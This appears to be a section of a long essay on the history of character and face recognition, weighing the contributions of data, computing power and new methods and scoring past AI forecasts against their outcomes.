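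Vapnik's two bets are the best comparison, since he made them on the same day with the same knowledge. He correctly doubted that a theory would arrive within five years, but wrongly concluded that people would stop using the networks.

The doubts that held up were mostly about a particular period or the machines of the day. Those that failed tended to be about a permanent limit or about what any machine would need. The wording partly explains this, because a claim about the near future leaves little time for a new method to refute it, while a claim about a permanent limit can be refuted at any time. Vapnik is an exception, since he gave a date and still lost his bet.

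Neural networks' success on one task was not a reliable sign that they would soon succeed on a neighbouring one. By April 2011 networks had already won competitions in reading handwriting, and Karpathy might have taken this as a sign that they would soon do well on photographs. But the Bell Labs doubters had a similar clue in 1991, when a network from LeCun's team at the same company had been reading ZIP code digits for two years. The doubters were still right, because networks did not outdo other methods on script until the late 2000s.

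## How much progress came from data, computing power and ideas

The pessimists mostly failed to foresee a change of method, but many AI researchers think the new methods mattered less than the data and computing power behind them. In the 2012 lecture in which he showed the Bell Labs bets, Geoffrey Hinton estimated that in the 1990s computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets were hundreds of times too small.

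Hinton also mentioned a missing idea, better starting weights. People usually began with weights that were too small. Training sends a correction backwards through the network, and each layer multiplies it by that layer's weights. If every layer halves the correction, only about a thousandth is left after ten layers. Better starting weights require no extra computation. Hinton made an exception for convolutional networks, which had worked with several layers all along.

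How much each contributed matters for forecasting because the price of computing has fallen fairly steadily for decades and forecasters can extrapolate it, while nobody knows when a new idea will arrive. But data, computing power and methods all improved over the same years, so falling error rates alone don't show how much progress came from each. Separating their effects takes experiments that change one and hold the others fixed.

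### The 1989 network, run again

In March 2022 Karpathy rebuilt the Bell Labs ZIP code network and tried to improve it with what researchers had learned since. The original digits have probably been lost, so he took digits from MNIST, shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels, and drew 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing, as many as in 1989. His copy misread 82 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

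He then tried modern training methods, about seven times as many training digits, and both together. The network's size hardly changed. The table gives the number of test digits the network misread.

| | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 | 54 |
| Methods of 2022 | 32 | 24 |

New methods alone removed 61% of the errors, and extra data alone removed 34%. Together they removed 58 errors, but the share due to data depends on which change came first. Data removed 28 errors when Karpathy added it to the old methods, but only 8 when he added it to the new ones, reducing the count from 32 to 24. Averaging the two orders attributes 18 of the 58 errors removed to data and 40 to methods. On a test of this size, chance could explain much of the drop from 32 to 24.

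The modern methods were several separate changes, which Karpathy made one after another on the original 7,291 digits.

| Change | Passes through the training digits | Test digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 82 |
| Train the network to give the right digit a high probability, instead of pushing ten outputs towards +1 or −1 | 23 | 87 |
| Use a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 72 |
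| Shift training images by up to one pixel at random | 60 | 43 |
| Switch off a random quarter of the values entering the largest layer during training, and use a simpler non-linear step | 80 | 32 |

The first change let the network learn its training digits perfectly, but it did slightly worse on the test because it was memorising them. Shifting the images helped most, accounting for 29 of the 50 errors removed. Karpathy counted this as a method because it doesn't require collecting or labelling new images. But it works by imitating a larger dataset, and if it counts as data, the other methods removed only 21 errors.

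Computing power also changed, though the two-by-two table doesn't show it. Karpathy estimated that the new methods nearly quadrupled the training time, from three days on the 1989 workstation to almost twelve. The run with more data and old methods made 100 passes through 50,000 digits, about 30 times as many training steps as the original, and would have taken about three months on the same workstation. More computing power did almost nothing by itself, since extra passes through the original digits with the original methods made little difference, but the gains from new methods and more data depended on it.

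Faster computing also makes it easier to find good methods. Researchers at Bell Labs had to wait three days to see whether a change had worked. Karpathy could repeat the original training run on his laptop in about 90 seconds, and he also knew which changes to try.

His experiment is therefore evidence that ideas mattered, at least for one small network and one easy set of digits. The Buffalo digits were much harder to read than MNIST, so the same changes might have helped less on real envelopes.

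### Data against network design

A 1989 experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, Martin and Pittman of MCC, an industry research consortium in Texas, trained networks on digits cut from bank cheques and on capital letters written with a stylus. They varied the number of training digits from 100 to 35,200, and separately varied the design of the network.

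Some of their networks had about 19,000 adjustable numbers and others had 142,000. Some connected every unit to the whole image, while others, like LeCun's, reused small grids of weights across it, which cut the adjustable numbers from 62,210 to 4,857. With large training sets, the design made little difference. The best networks misread about 4% of digits, and a person looking at the same cut-out digits misread 3.4%. Clerks who typed the amounts directly from the cheques made almost no mistakes, because they saw the original digits, some of which were damaged by the program that separated them.

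Martin and Pittman advised developers to spend their limited resources on a large, representative collection of examples instead of trying many designs. Their result is compatible with Karpathy's because they changed the layout of the network and trained every version in much the same way, while most of Karpathy's gains came from changes to training, including the shifted images. Also, an experiment like theirs can compare only designs that people have already thought of.

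Reusing weights helped a little when there were few training examples. This may partly explain why LeCun's team, which trained on only 7,291 digits, found a larger advantage over a fully connected network.

The experiment also gave an early sign of a gap in the theory, which Larry Jackel later bet would close. A formula by Eric Baum and David Haussler implied that the largest networks needed roughly a million examples to reach a 10% error rate, but about 5,000 were enough. The formula covered the worst case over every possible task, and recognising characters is evidently much easier.

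### Learning curves

The effect of data is easiest to see in nearest-neighbour recognition, which doesn't gradually adjust weights. The program stores labelled digits and gives a new digit the label of the most similar one. Smith, Bourgoin and colleagues (1994), in *Handwritten character classification using nearest neighbor in large databases*, tested three ways of measuring similarity on nearly 225,000 digits from NIST. The error rate fell by more than half with each tenfold increase in stored digits, from 10 to 100,000. Their systems reached about 99% accuracy.

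A steady fall like this follows a simple formula, in which *E* is the error rate, *n* is the number of examples, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from the results:

$$E(n) = a\,n^{-b}$$

If errors halve with every tenfold increase in data, then 10⁻ᵇ = ½, so *b* is about 0.30. Doubling the data multiplies the error rate by 2⁻⁰·³⁰, or about 0.81, which removes about 19% of the errors.

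Suppose a program with 100,000 stored digits misreads 100 out of 10,000 test digits. With 200,000 stored digits, it would misread about 81. It would need a million to get down to 50 errors, and about 21 million to get down to 20, the Bell Labs estimate for people on MNIST. The second 100,000 digits remove 19 errors, but the next 800,000 remove only 31. A laboratory that adds the same amount of data every year will therefore make less progress each year, even though the formula has not changed.

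Larger databases also need more computing power, since a program that checks every stored digit does 10,000 times as much work with 100,000 digits as with 10. Pérez-Cortes, Llobet and Arlandis, in *Fast and Accurate Handwritten Character Recognition Using Approximate Nearest Neighbours Search*, found that searching for a close match instead of the closest is about as accurate and takes a fraction of the time. Here a better idea made a large database practical without more computing power.

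More data also helped with writing other than digits, and with more than one method. *The effect of large training set sizes*, by Rowley, Goyal and Bennett, reports experiments at Microsoft with two programs that read writing from a digital pen, a nearest-neighbour program for Japanese characters and a neural network for English cursive. Both became more accurate with more examples, even when the program had limited capacity to represent what it learned.

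More training examples cannot eliminate every error, because a damaged "c" and a damaged "e" can look exactly alike. In *Large-scale simulation studies in image pattern recognition*, Ho and Baird (1997) used a mathematical model of how documents degrade to generate several million images of printed characters with random defects. Because they knew exactly how each image had been made, they could estimate the lowest error rate that any reader could achieve, and the accuracy that particular programs would reach with unlimited examples.

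*Asymptotic accuracy of two-class discrimination* describes a related experiment that used simulated images to train three very different programs to distinguish two easily confused characters. All three reached about 99.9% accuracy, with no statistically detectable difference between them. The researchers concluded that the quality of the training data was probably the dominant factor. This supports the case for data, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the supply of examples was unlimited, unlike that of real census forms, and came from exactly the same source as the test images.

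Engineers can also make some of the missing data themselves. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt ranked having the largest possible training set first among their recommendations and using convolutional networks second. They enlarged their own training set by distorting existing digits, partly to imitate the wobble of the hand muscles. This required knowing how handwriting varies, so the most important data in their experiments also depended on an idea.

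### How many faces are enough

Google's FaceNet provides a similar curve for faces. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a convolutional network to place every photograph at a point in a space of 128 dimensions, so that photographs of one person end up close together. The training examples came in threes: a photograph, another of the same person and one of somebody else. If *a*, *p* and *n* are the points for these three photographs, the training tries to satisfy

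$$\lVert a-p\rVert^2 + 0.2 < \lVert a-n\rVert^2$$

The squared distance to the stranger had to exceed the squared distance to the same person by at least 0.2. Most random sets of three photos already met this rule, so the network learned nothing from them. The program therefore looked for photos of strangers that were close enough to break the rule.

To test the effect of data, the team trained one fairly small network for 700 hours on collections of different sizes. They measured how often it rejected pairs of photographs of the same person, at a false accept rate of 0.1%.

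| Training images | False reject rate |
|---|---|
| 2.6 million | 23.7% |
| 26 million | 14.9% |
| 52 million | 14.9% |
| 260 million | 13.8% |

The first tenfold increase in data removed 37% of the errors. (The paper's text gives 60%, which doesn't match its own figures.) The second removed only about 7%. Doubling the data removes about 13% of the errors at the first rate and about 2% at the second.

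The gains may have flattened because the team held the network's size and training time fixed, leaving it too little capacity or time to use 260 million images. Schroff and colleagues thought the effect of more data might be larger for larger networks. If so, data and computing power are complements, and an experiment that increases one while holding the other fixed will understate the contribution of both.

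FaceNet also compared networks that did different amounts of calculation. The smallest needed 20 million operations per image and, on another test, wrongly rejected 48.1% of pairs of photos of the same person. The best needed 1.6 billion and rejected 10.6%. Computing power clearly helped, though the networks also differed in design. Two of the largest did about the same amount of calculation with similar accuracy, but the design of one needed only a twentieth as many weights.

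Better cropping, a much simpler change, removed two-thirds of the errors on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The same network made errors on 1.13% of pairs when it received the middle of each picture, and on 0.37% when a separate program first found the face and cropped the picture around it. The first tenfold increase in data removed a smaller share of errors on the other test.

### Large plain networks on graphics cards

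The best experiment on computing power used MNIST. By 2010 the most accurate programs on that test were complicated. Some were convolutional, some combined neural networks with support vector machines, and some trained their layers one at a time before training them together. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether this complexity was necessary. They used the plainest kind of network, in which every unit takes in all the values from the layer before, and trained it with the standard method from the 1980s. But they ran the training on a graphics card, a chip for drawing video game images, which was about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

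| Hidden layers | Weights | Training time | Misread out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 23 hours | 49 |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 44 hours | 46 |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 67 hours | 41 |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 115 hours | 35 |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 108 hours | 44 |

The network with 12.1 million weights beat the best published results, which were 39 and 40 mistakes. Training it at a fortieth of the speed would have taken about six months. Cireşan's team reported that computing power per euro had been growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 every decade, and suggested that this might matter more than advances in algorithms and software.

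Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, partly because the margin of four or five digits could be due to chance. All of the networks also trained on distorted images, which were newly generated before each pass, so a network rarely trained on the same image twice. Without these images, a network with 12 million weights could have memorised the 60,000 originals. The experiment therefore varied the size of the network while keeping a very large supply of artificial data fixed. With that supply, a network with nine times as many weights made 29% fewer errors, or about 10% fewer per doubling.

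The comparison with convolutional networks also weakens the case for computing power. In 2003, using ordinary processors and similar distortions, Simard's team made 40 mistakes with a convolutional network and 70 with a plain network of 800 hidden units. The idea of convolution had therefore brought nearly the accuracy that plain networks reached with graphics cards seven years later. In 2011 Cireşan's group reduced the plain networks' count to 31 by combining several of them (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*). A year later, its committee of convolutional networks made 23 mistakes. Convolution still helped when computing power was plentiful, and the two worked best together.

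This supports much of Hinton's diagnosis. Researchers had mostly concluded that deep plain networks did not work, when in fact they had not been able to train one for long enough. But networks small enough for the computers of the 1990s could already read cheques, so slow computers held back work on photographs and speech more than work on digits.

### Two jumps in face recognition

NIST's tests show two periods of rapid improvement, and its researchers explained them in different ways.

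The first was from 2002 to 2006. Jonathon Phillips, who ran the tests, told MIT Technology Review for its article *Better Face-Recognition Software* that the improvement needed to reach NIST's target was due "in large measure" to high-resolution photographs and three-dimensional face scans. A scan records the shape of a face directly, so changes in lighting affect it much less. High-resolution photographs show skin texture, and Ralph Gross of Carnegie Mellon University told the magazine that adding it could raise accuracy by 20 to 25%.

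Phillips's explanation covers only part of the improvement. Better cameras cannot explain the nearly eightfold drop in errors on the visa photographs, because both tests used the same ones. Errors fell a further threefold with high-resolution studio photographs, so better pictures probably account for the smaller part of the gain. The cause of the larger part is unclear because, as Phillips said, most of the companies had not disclosed their methods.

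The second jump was a roughly eighteenfold drop in missed searches between 2013 and 2018, which Grother and colleagues attributed to the industry's switch to convolutional networks.

The central idea was not new by then. FaceNet's paper cites the 1989 ZIP code paper for both its type of network and its training method. Something else must have changed in the 24 years before 2013, and Grother and colleagues mention several possibilities. Early research on faces with convolutional networks used photographs of around 10,000 people, while later work used around 10 million. Researchers had also invented better designs, including much deeper networks. NIST cannot say how much each change contributed, because it tests companies' finished programs without seeing how they work or what data they were trained on.

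FaceNet's curve gives a rough estimate of how much data contributed. If each tenfold increase in data removed 37% of the errors, a thousandfold increase would cut them about fourfold, compared with the eighteenfold drop that NIST measured. The tests are too different for this to be more than a guess, but data alone probably does not explain the improvement. A proper answer would need the equivalent of Karpathy's table for faces, with the pre-2013 programs trained on photographs of 10 million people and modern convolutional networks trained on the small collections of the 1990s. Without those two results, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from convolutional networks and how much from data and computing power.

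### The bitter lesson

The most influential statement of the case for computing power comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. In a short essay, Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that 70 years of AI research had taught the same thing repeatedly. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
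2. They work as if the available computing power were fixed, although it grows enormously over slightly more than the length of a typical research project.
3. The built-in knowledge then stops helping and can even get in the way, because it makes the programs more complicated and harder to scale up.
4. General methods that can use any amount of computing power, mainly search and learning, overtake them.

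Sutton's examples include chess, where a program that relied on deep search beat the world champion in 1997, and speech recognition, where hidden Markov models beat programs that built in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, he wrote, researchers once looked for edges and other features they had designed by hand, but have since discarded them all, and modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". (Invariance means that a certain change, such as moving a letter within the picture, should not affect the answer.) He concluded that researchers should build in methods that can discover things, and leave out what people have already discovered.

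Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, singled out that concession in *A Better Lesson*, a reply he published within about a week. Convolution is a human design based on the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and he thought that making a network learn this from scratch would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. He also argued that people had shifted their effort to collecting millions of examples, choosing the labels and designing a network for each problem, which he regarded as another way of building in knowledge.

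Brooks added that the missing knowledge causes mistakes. One network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a speed limit sign. He wrote that people would not make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, and they see the same colour under different lighting. He also objected that only very large companies could afford the computing power, that chips were improving more slowly, and that a human brain runs on 20 watts. He thought researchers should compare the total cost of each approach, including the human work.

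KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) reviewed Brooks's reply and a similar one by the Oxford researcher Shimon Whiteson. Both researchers argued that even Sutton's own examples depended on a lot of human ingenuity. The article adds that programs that search for network designs can beat human designers, but that people still choose the components the search can use.

The history of reading machines supports Sutton on one kind of knowledge, the features and rules that people wrote by hand. Features that programs learned from examples eventually outperformed hand-made lists such as IBM's "lakes" and "bays", and statistical models outperformed rules for cutting cursive words into letters.

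Convolution has lasted much longer. It contains information only about pictures in general, not about digits or noses, and this may be why it kept helping as computers got faster. A commenter on Brooks's post described the aim well, as building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. The idea that an "A" can appear anywhere on the page does this. A rule that a capital "A" has exactly one enclosed area would wrongly reject some A's typed on the worn or faulty typewriters of 1961.

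A 2020 experiment was a fairly direct test of whether even convolution is needed. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google built an image recogniser from the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with very little built-in knowledge about pictures. When they trained it on about 1.3 million photographs, it was somewhat less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. With about 300 million, it did as well or better. Brooks was right that learning the structure of images from scratch takes a lot of data and computing power, but as Sutton argued, it eventually becomes practical. When Karpathy tried a tiny transformer on his 7,291 digits in 2022, it could not match the convolutional network.

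### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Commentators still cite the same history to argue for scale. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* holds that performance follows scale more reliably than clever design, and gives the victory of convolutional networks over hand-designed features as one of its three main examples. Brooks used the same networks as his first example of human design. Neither the essay nor Brooks's reply separates the contribution of the design from that of the computing power. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found that the field had largely followed Sutton's principles. But a survey of papers shows what researchers chose to work on, not how accurate their programs would have been with less data or slower chips.

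The research group Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested some of the main innovations from those years one at a time on small models. Together these accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, and adding other innovations from published work still left the total below a hundredfold.

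They found most of the missing gain by comparing the transformer, at several sizes, with the LSTM, a recurrent network of the kind that Graves and Schmidhuber had used to read Arabic handwriting. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power, so most of its value had not shown up in a test on small models. Many of the other innovations they tried gave about the same benefit at every size. The large total relies on extrapolation beyond the sizes they tested, and their experiments were on language rather than handwriting, but the pattern matches what Karpathy noticed in 2022. Several of the best-known inventions since 1989, such as the shortcuts between layers in very deep networks, did not help him because his network was too small to need them.

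The same problem makes it hard to explain why general-purpose models have become so good at reading old manuscripts. Mark Humphries saw Gemini's rapid improvement as support for Sutton's principle. The improvement is consistent with that principle but doesn't test it, because Google has not published how much of the gain came from more computing power, more or better data, or changes in method.

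## Scoring the predictions

Scoring a forecast requires only the claim, a deadline and a dated outcome. It doesn't require knowing what drove progress, because a forecast can come true for reasons its author did not foresee, as Suen's forecast of about 1973 did.

### From wording to error

The procedure has five steps.

1. Find the original wording. Later versions lose qualifications, as when a magazine article about the 2006 face recognition tests left out the words "on unfamiliar faces".
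2. Date it. The computer file of John McCarthy's memo on character reading carries the date 21 August 1980, so "less than five years" ended in August 1985.
3. Fix a resolution criterion. Anyone who does this now already knows the outcomes and may be tempted to choose the criterion that gives the desired verdict. A partial remedy is to score every prediction twice. The looser criterion accepts a demonstration, restricted input or a single expensive machine. The stricter one requires the machine to do the job the forecaster seems to have had in mind, on ordinary material.
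4. Date the outcome under each criterion.
5. Subtract the deadline from the outcome. An error of +10 means that the event came ten years late, and 0 means that it came by the deadline.

In the table, the vague deadlines "soon" and "a few years" mean five years, "the near future" and "the foreseeable future" mean ten, and "the late 1970s" means 1979. Two of the forecasts are new. Muehlhauser quotes one, which Claude Shannon made in 1963 about simulated nerve nets. The other comes from a panel of 41 AI experts, whose answers IEEE Spectrum (1974) published.

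| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Outcome, looser criterion | Outcome, stricter criterion | Error in years (looser / stricter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reifler, 1957 | a device that reads a whole page at a glance | 1959 | 1961, a page reader for typing | about 1988, office software | +2 / +29 |
| Estimates reported by Bar-Hillel, 1959 | a reliable, versatile print reader | 1964 | about 1972, Grafix I | about 1988, office software | +8 / +24 |
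| Minot, 1959 | "much more complicated" visual tasks | 1964 | 1964, IBM's date reader | 1996, handwritten cheques | 0 / +32 |
| Bledsoe, 1963 | recognition of thousands of faces | 1968 | 2002, first fair test | the same | +34 |
| Oettinger, 1963 | machines will read only very uniform print | 1973 | about 1972, Grafix I | about 1988, office software | wrong / right |
| Shannon, 1963 | no spectacular results from simulated nerve nets | 1983 | 1989, ZIP code digits | the same | right |
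| Dreyfus, 1965 | no digital computer can recognise varied, distorted patterns | none | 1989, ZIP code digits | 2010s, ordinary photographs | wrong after 24 years or more |
| Suen, about 1973 | character recognition a prominent technology | 1993 | early 1990s, common in offices | the same | 0 |
| Panel of 41 AI experts, 1974 | prototypes that identify people by face, voice or fingerprint | 1979 | 1973, 20 faces | 2002, thousands of faces | 0 / +23 |
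| McCarthy, 1980 | a cost-effective reader attached to a computer | August 1985 | by 1985, books for scholars | about 1988, office software | 0 / +3 |
| Hofstadter, 1985 | human flexibility with letters needs full-scale AI | none | 2010s, odd typefaces | open | wrong / open |
| Bell Labs researchers, 1991 | no reading of unformatted script | 2001 | 1997, postal addresses | 2025, old letters | wrong / right |
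| GRiD's president, 1991 | 20 million pen computers sold in four years | 1995 | 1.6 million handhelds of all kinds in 1996 | the same | at least 3 times too high |
| Leibs and Bixby, 1992 | machines that read script | 1997 | 1997, postal addresses | 2025, old letters | 0 / +28 |
| Dataquest, Bajarin, Forrester and BIS, 1992 | 1 to 3 million pen computers a year | 1995 | about 0.5 million rugged tablets in 1996 | the same | 2 to 6 times too high |
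| Jackel, 1995 | a theory of why large networks work | March 2000 | 1998, Bartlett's bound | still missing in 2017 | 0 / +17 or more |
| Vapnik, 1995 | nobody sane will use networks like those of 1995 | March 2005 | banks used them throughout | the same | wrong |
| Visionics, 2001 | airport cameras that pick out wanted people | 2001 | 2002, about half of attempts | early 2020s, London streets | +1 / about +20 |
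| NIST, after the 2002 test | 2% false rejects at 0.1% false accepts | 2006 | 0.8% on new studio photographs | 2.6% on the original visa photographs | met / narrowly missed |
| Karpathy, 2011 | the best program will stall at 85 to 90% on CIFAR-10 | none | December 2012, 90.5% | the same | wrong after 20 months |

Eight rows contain predictions that a capability would arrive by a given date. They come from Reifler, Bar-Hillel's sources, Minot, Bledsoe, the 1974 panel, McCarthy, Leibs and Bixby, and Visionics. By the looser criterion, four of the eight came true on time and the median error is half a year. By the stricter one, all eight failed and the median error is 26 years. Depending on the criterion, a writer could use the same accurate dates to argue that experts forecast well or badly.

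Some doubters' predictions also change from right to wrong under the looser criterion. If reading addresses with the help of a list of streets counts as reading script, Leibs and Bixby were right and the Bell Labs researchers were wrong, but these verdicts reverse if the machine has to read a letter from a stranger. Oettinger's forecast was also right or wrong depending on whether one microfilm reader costing over $2 million counts.

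### McCarthy's Brier score

In *Optical Character Reading Is Still an Unsolved Problem*, McCarthy gave his five-year forecast an "extremely high probability" of success. Suppose that this means 95%. The forecast then has one of two Brier scores, depending on whether it counts as true or false:

$$(0.95 - 1)^2 = 0.0025 \qquad\qquad (0.95 - 0)^2 = 0.9025$$

The score on the left applies if McCarthy meant that a machine would be reading books into a computer for paying users by August 1985, which was happening by then. The score on the right applies if he meant that a secretary would be able to buy a reader and use it to put a letter into the office computer. The scores differ by a factor of 361 only because of how the forecast is interpreted.

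The choice of 95% matters much less. If "extremely high" means 90%, the score for a failed forecast is 0.81, and if it means 99%, the score is 0.98. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by saying 50% every time.

A third possible verdict is that McCarthy's forecast should not count. It was conditional on people giving up the myth that the problem was already solved, and his defenders could say that this never happened. Forecasting tournaments cancel a conditional question if the condition isn't met, but that works here only if somebody wrote down beforehand how to tell whether people had given up the myth.

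A single score is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 95% will still be wrong about once in 20 forecasts, and will have an average Brier score of about 0.05 over many forecasts. Pooling the eight capability forecasts helps a little. If every forecaster had meant 80%, their average score would be 0.34 by the looser criterion and 0.64 by the stricter one. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than either.

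### Forecasts nobody made

The most quoted forecast in the early history of AI may not be genuine. In November 1970 Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car, among other things. If scored as quoted, the forecast would be a miss, with a deadline of 1978.

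Muehlhauser traced what the people involved said about the article. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, denied making the statement, and later said that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article also has errors that anyone can check. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could travel around the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

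This doesn't make Minsky a cautious forecaster. He wrote in his own 1967 book that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He later said that his view at the time was closer to McCarthy's joke that it would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky repeating that joke is from 1981. A fair list would replace the Life quotation with the 1967 sentence. Minsky would still have been wrong, but about a vaguer claim with a deadline in the 1990s instead of 1978.

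Herbert Simon did predict in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but the prediction is usually quoted without its context. Simon went on to say that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. For this reason, Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines can also do, so the context is a weaker defense of the prediction than Muehlhauser's doubt suggests. It does rule out the popular reading that Simon expected everybody to be out of work by 1980.

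### Which forecasts survive

Striking failures get repeated, and later readers often learn of them from people who were looking for failures. Reifler's page reader and the five-year estimates of 1959 are well known because Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus used them as evidence against their colleagues. Routine promises are less well documented. The table omits the delivery promises that Stevens recorded for the National Bureau of Standards in 1961, such as IBM's for its 1418 reader, because her survey went to press before their deadlines and so doesn't show whether the companies met them.

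Researchers who expected slow progress also tended not to publish forecasts. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI papers contain nothing about how quickly the field would advance, and suggests that doubters had less reason to write about it. He also examined a widely used collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI. About 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who compiled it belonged to the same circles as many of the forecasters, so other compilers might have produced a different list.

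Claims with no deadline distort a list in the opposite direction, because they can come true but can never fail. IBM's prediction, which Fund quotes, that machines would "eventually" read handwriting and Stevens's that they would "ultimately" read unrestricted print both came true. A list that counts such claims only after they come true makes its forecasters look better than they were.

Minsky offered a purer example at a panel discussion in 1961. He said he would bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly, and that eventually it could read script faster too. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Nobody has settled the bet. The 704 did roughly 12,000 arithmetic operations a second, so running the 1989 Bell Labs digit network, with its 64,660 connections, would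 have taken it more than five seconds per digit. A person reads many letters in a second. A method that needed less computation might have won Minsky the bet, at least for a single typeface.

The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in giving ranges. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 his best guess for when machines would start designing better machines was 1978, and in 1970 he expected a machine that far surpassed any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. None of these machines appeared by the dates he gave. Good was no more accurate than his colleagues, but his dates and ranges let readers measure how far he missed and see how his estimates changed.

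### The surveys of 1972 and 1973

Asking a whole group the same question avoids some of these problems, because the group includes people who would never have published a forecast. The earliest known survey of this kind dates from 1972. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Michie included them because he thought there was no objective basis for such forecasts.

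By Muehlhauser's count, 27% of respondents said it would take 20 years or less to build a computer with adult human intelligence, 32% said between 20 and 50, and 42% said more than 50. The first group was wrong by 1992. By most definitions the middle group was wrong by 2022, so only the most sceptical group could still be right. The respondents do not seem to have given probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

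Even this result depends on how one reads the answers. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, which appears to describe the same data, reports that almost all the respondents expected to wait more than twenty years. The difference probably comes from the people who chose "20 years", whom Muehlhauser counts as expecting it within that time. On his reading, more than a quarter of the experts' predictions had failed by 1992, compared with hardly any on AI Impacts' reading. AI Impacts also notes that Michie's article contains little about the method, and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

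Michie also reported answers about industrial spin-offs, links with brain research and the risk that machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called that risk negligible. None of the questions he reported was about machines reading text or recognising people.

In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) drew up a list of 21 imaginary products and asked 41 experts when each would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own.

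One product was a system that would automatically recognise individuals by "voice prints, fingerprints, or facial matching". The researchers noted that it was then difficult to distinguish more than 50 to 100 faces, voices or fingerprints, and that a system might soon be practical if people described the important features for the machine. The experts expected fully automatic prototypes by the late 1970s.

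For faces, the forecast was either trivially true, given Kanade's program of 1973, or 23 years too early. The word "or" makes it even easier to satisfy, because a fingerprint machine alone would have been enough. To use the item, a scorer would have to split it into three forecasts, which the experts might have dated differently.

IEEE Spectrum's article names 13 of the 21 products, and none of the 13 is a machine for reading print or handwriting. The closest is a typewriter that takes dictation, with prototypes expected by the mid-1980s. Participants in a workshop held alongside the survey agreed that all the products pictured in the article were likely to be available within 15 years, by about 1989.

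Firschein and his colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their method. Answering all three rounds took about five hours, and some experts who disagreed with the approach filled in the questionnaire half-heartedly. Most experts rated themselves moderately expert, because modest experts and overconfident novices gave themselves similar ratings, so the ratings were little help in deciding whose answers to trust. The researchers also warned of a tendency to overestimate what will happen soon and underestimate what will happen later. Judged by the stricter criterion, the identification forecast made the first of these errors.

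### Armstrong and Sotala's study

The best-known attempt to analyse AI forecasts in bulk is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which drew on a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the middle of a range, the year to which the forecaster had given a 50% chance, or the median answer when a source reported several experts. This makes the forecasts comparable but discards anything the forecasters said about their uncertainty.

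The forecasts disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Of the 95 forecasts, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. This fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. The study found no support for another joke, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

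The study's famous result, that experts' forecasts looked just like everybody else's, is a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet has no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how the forecaster reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. An AI researcher who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, and five people, including Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

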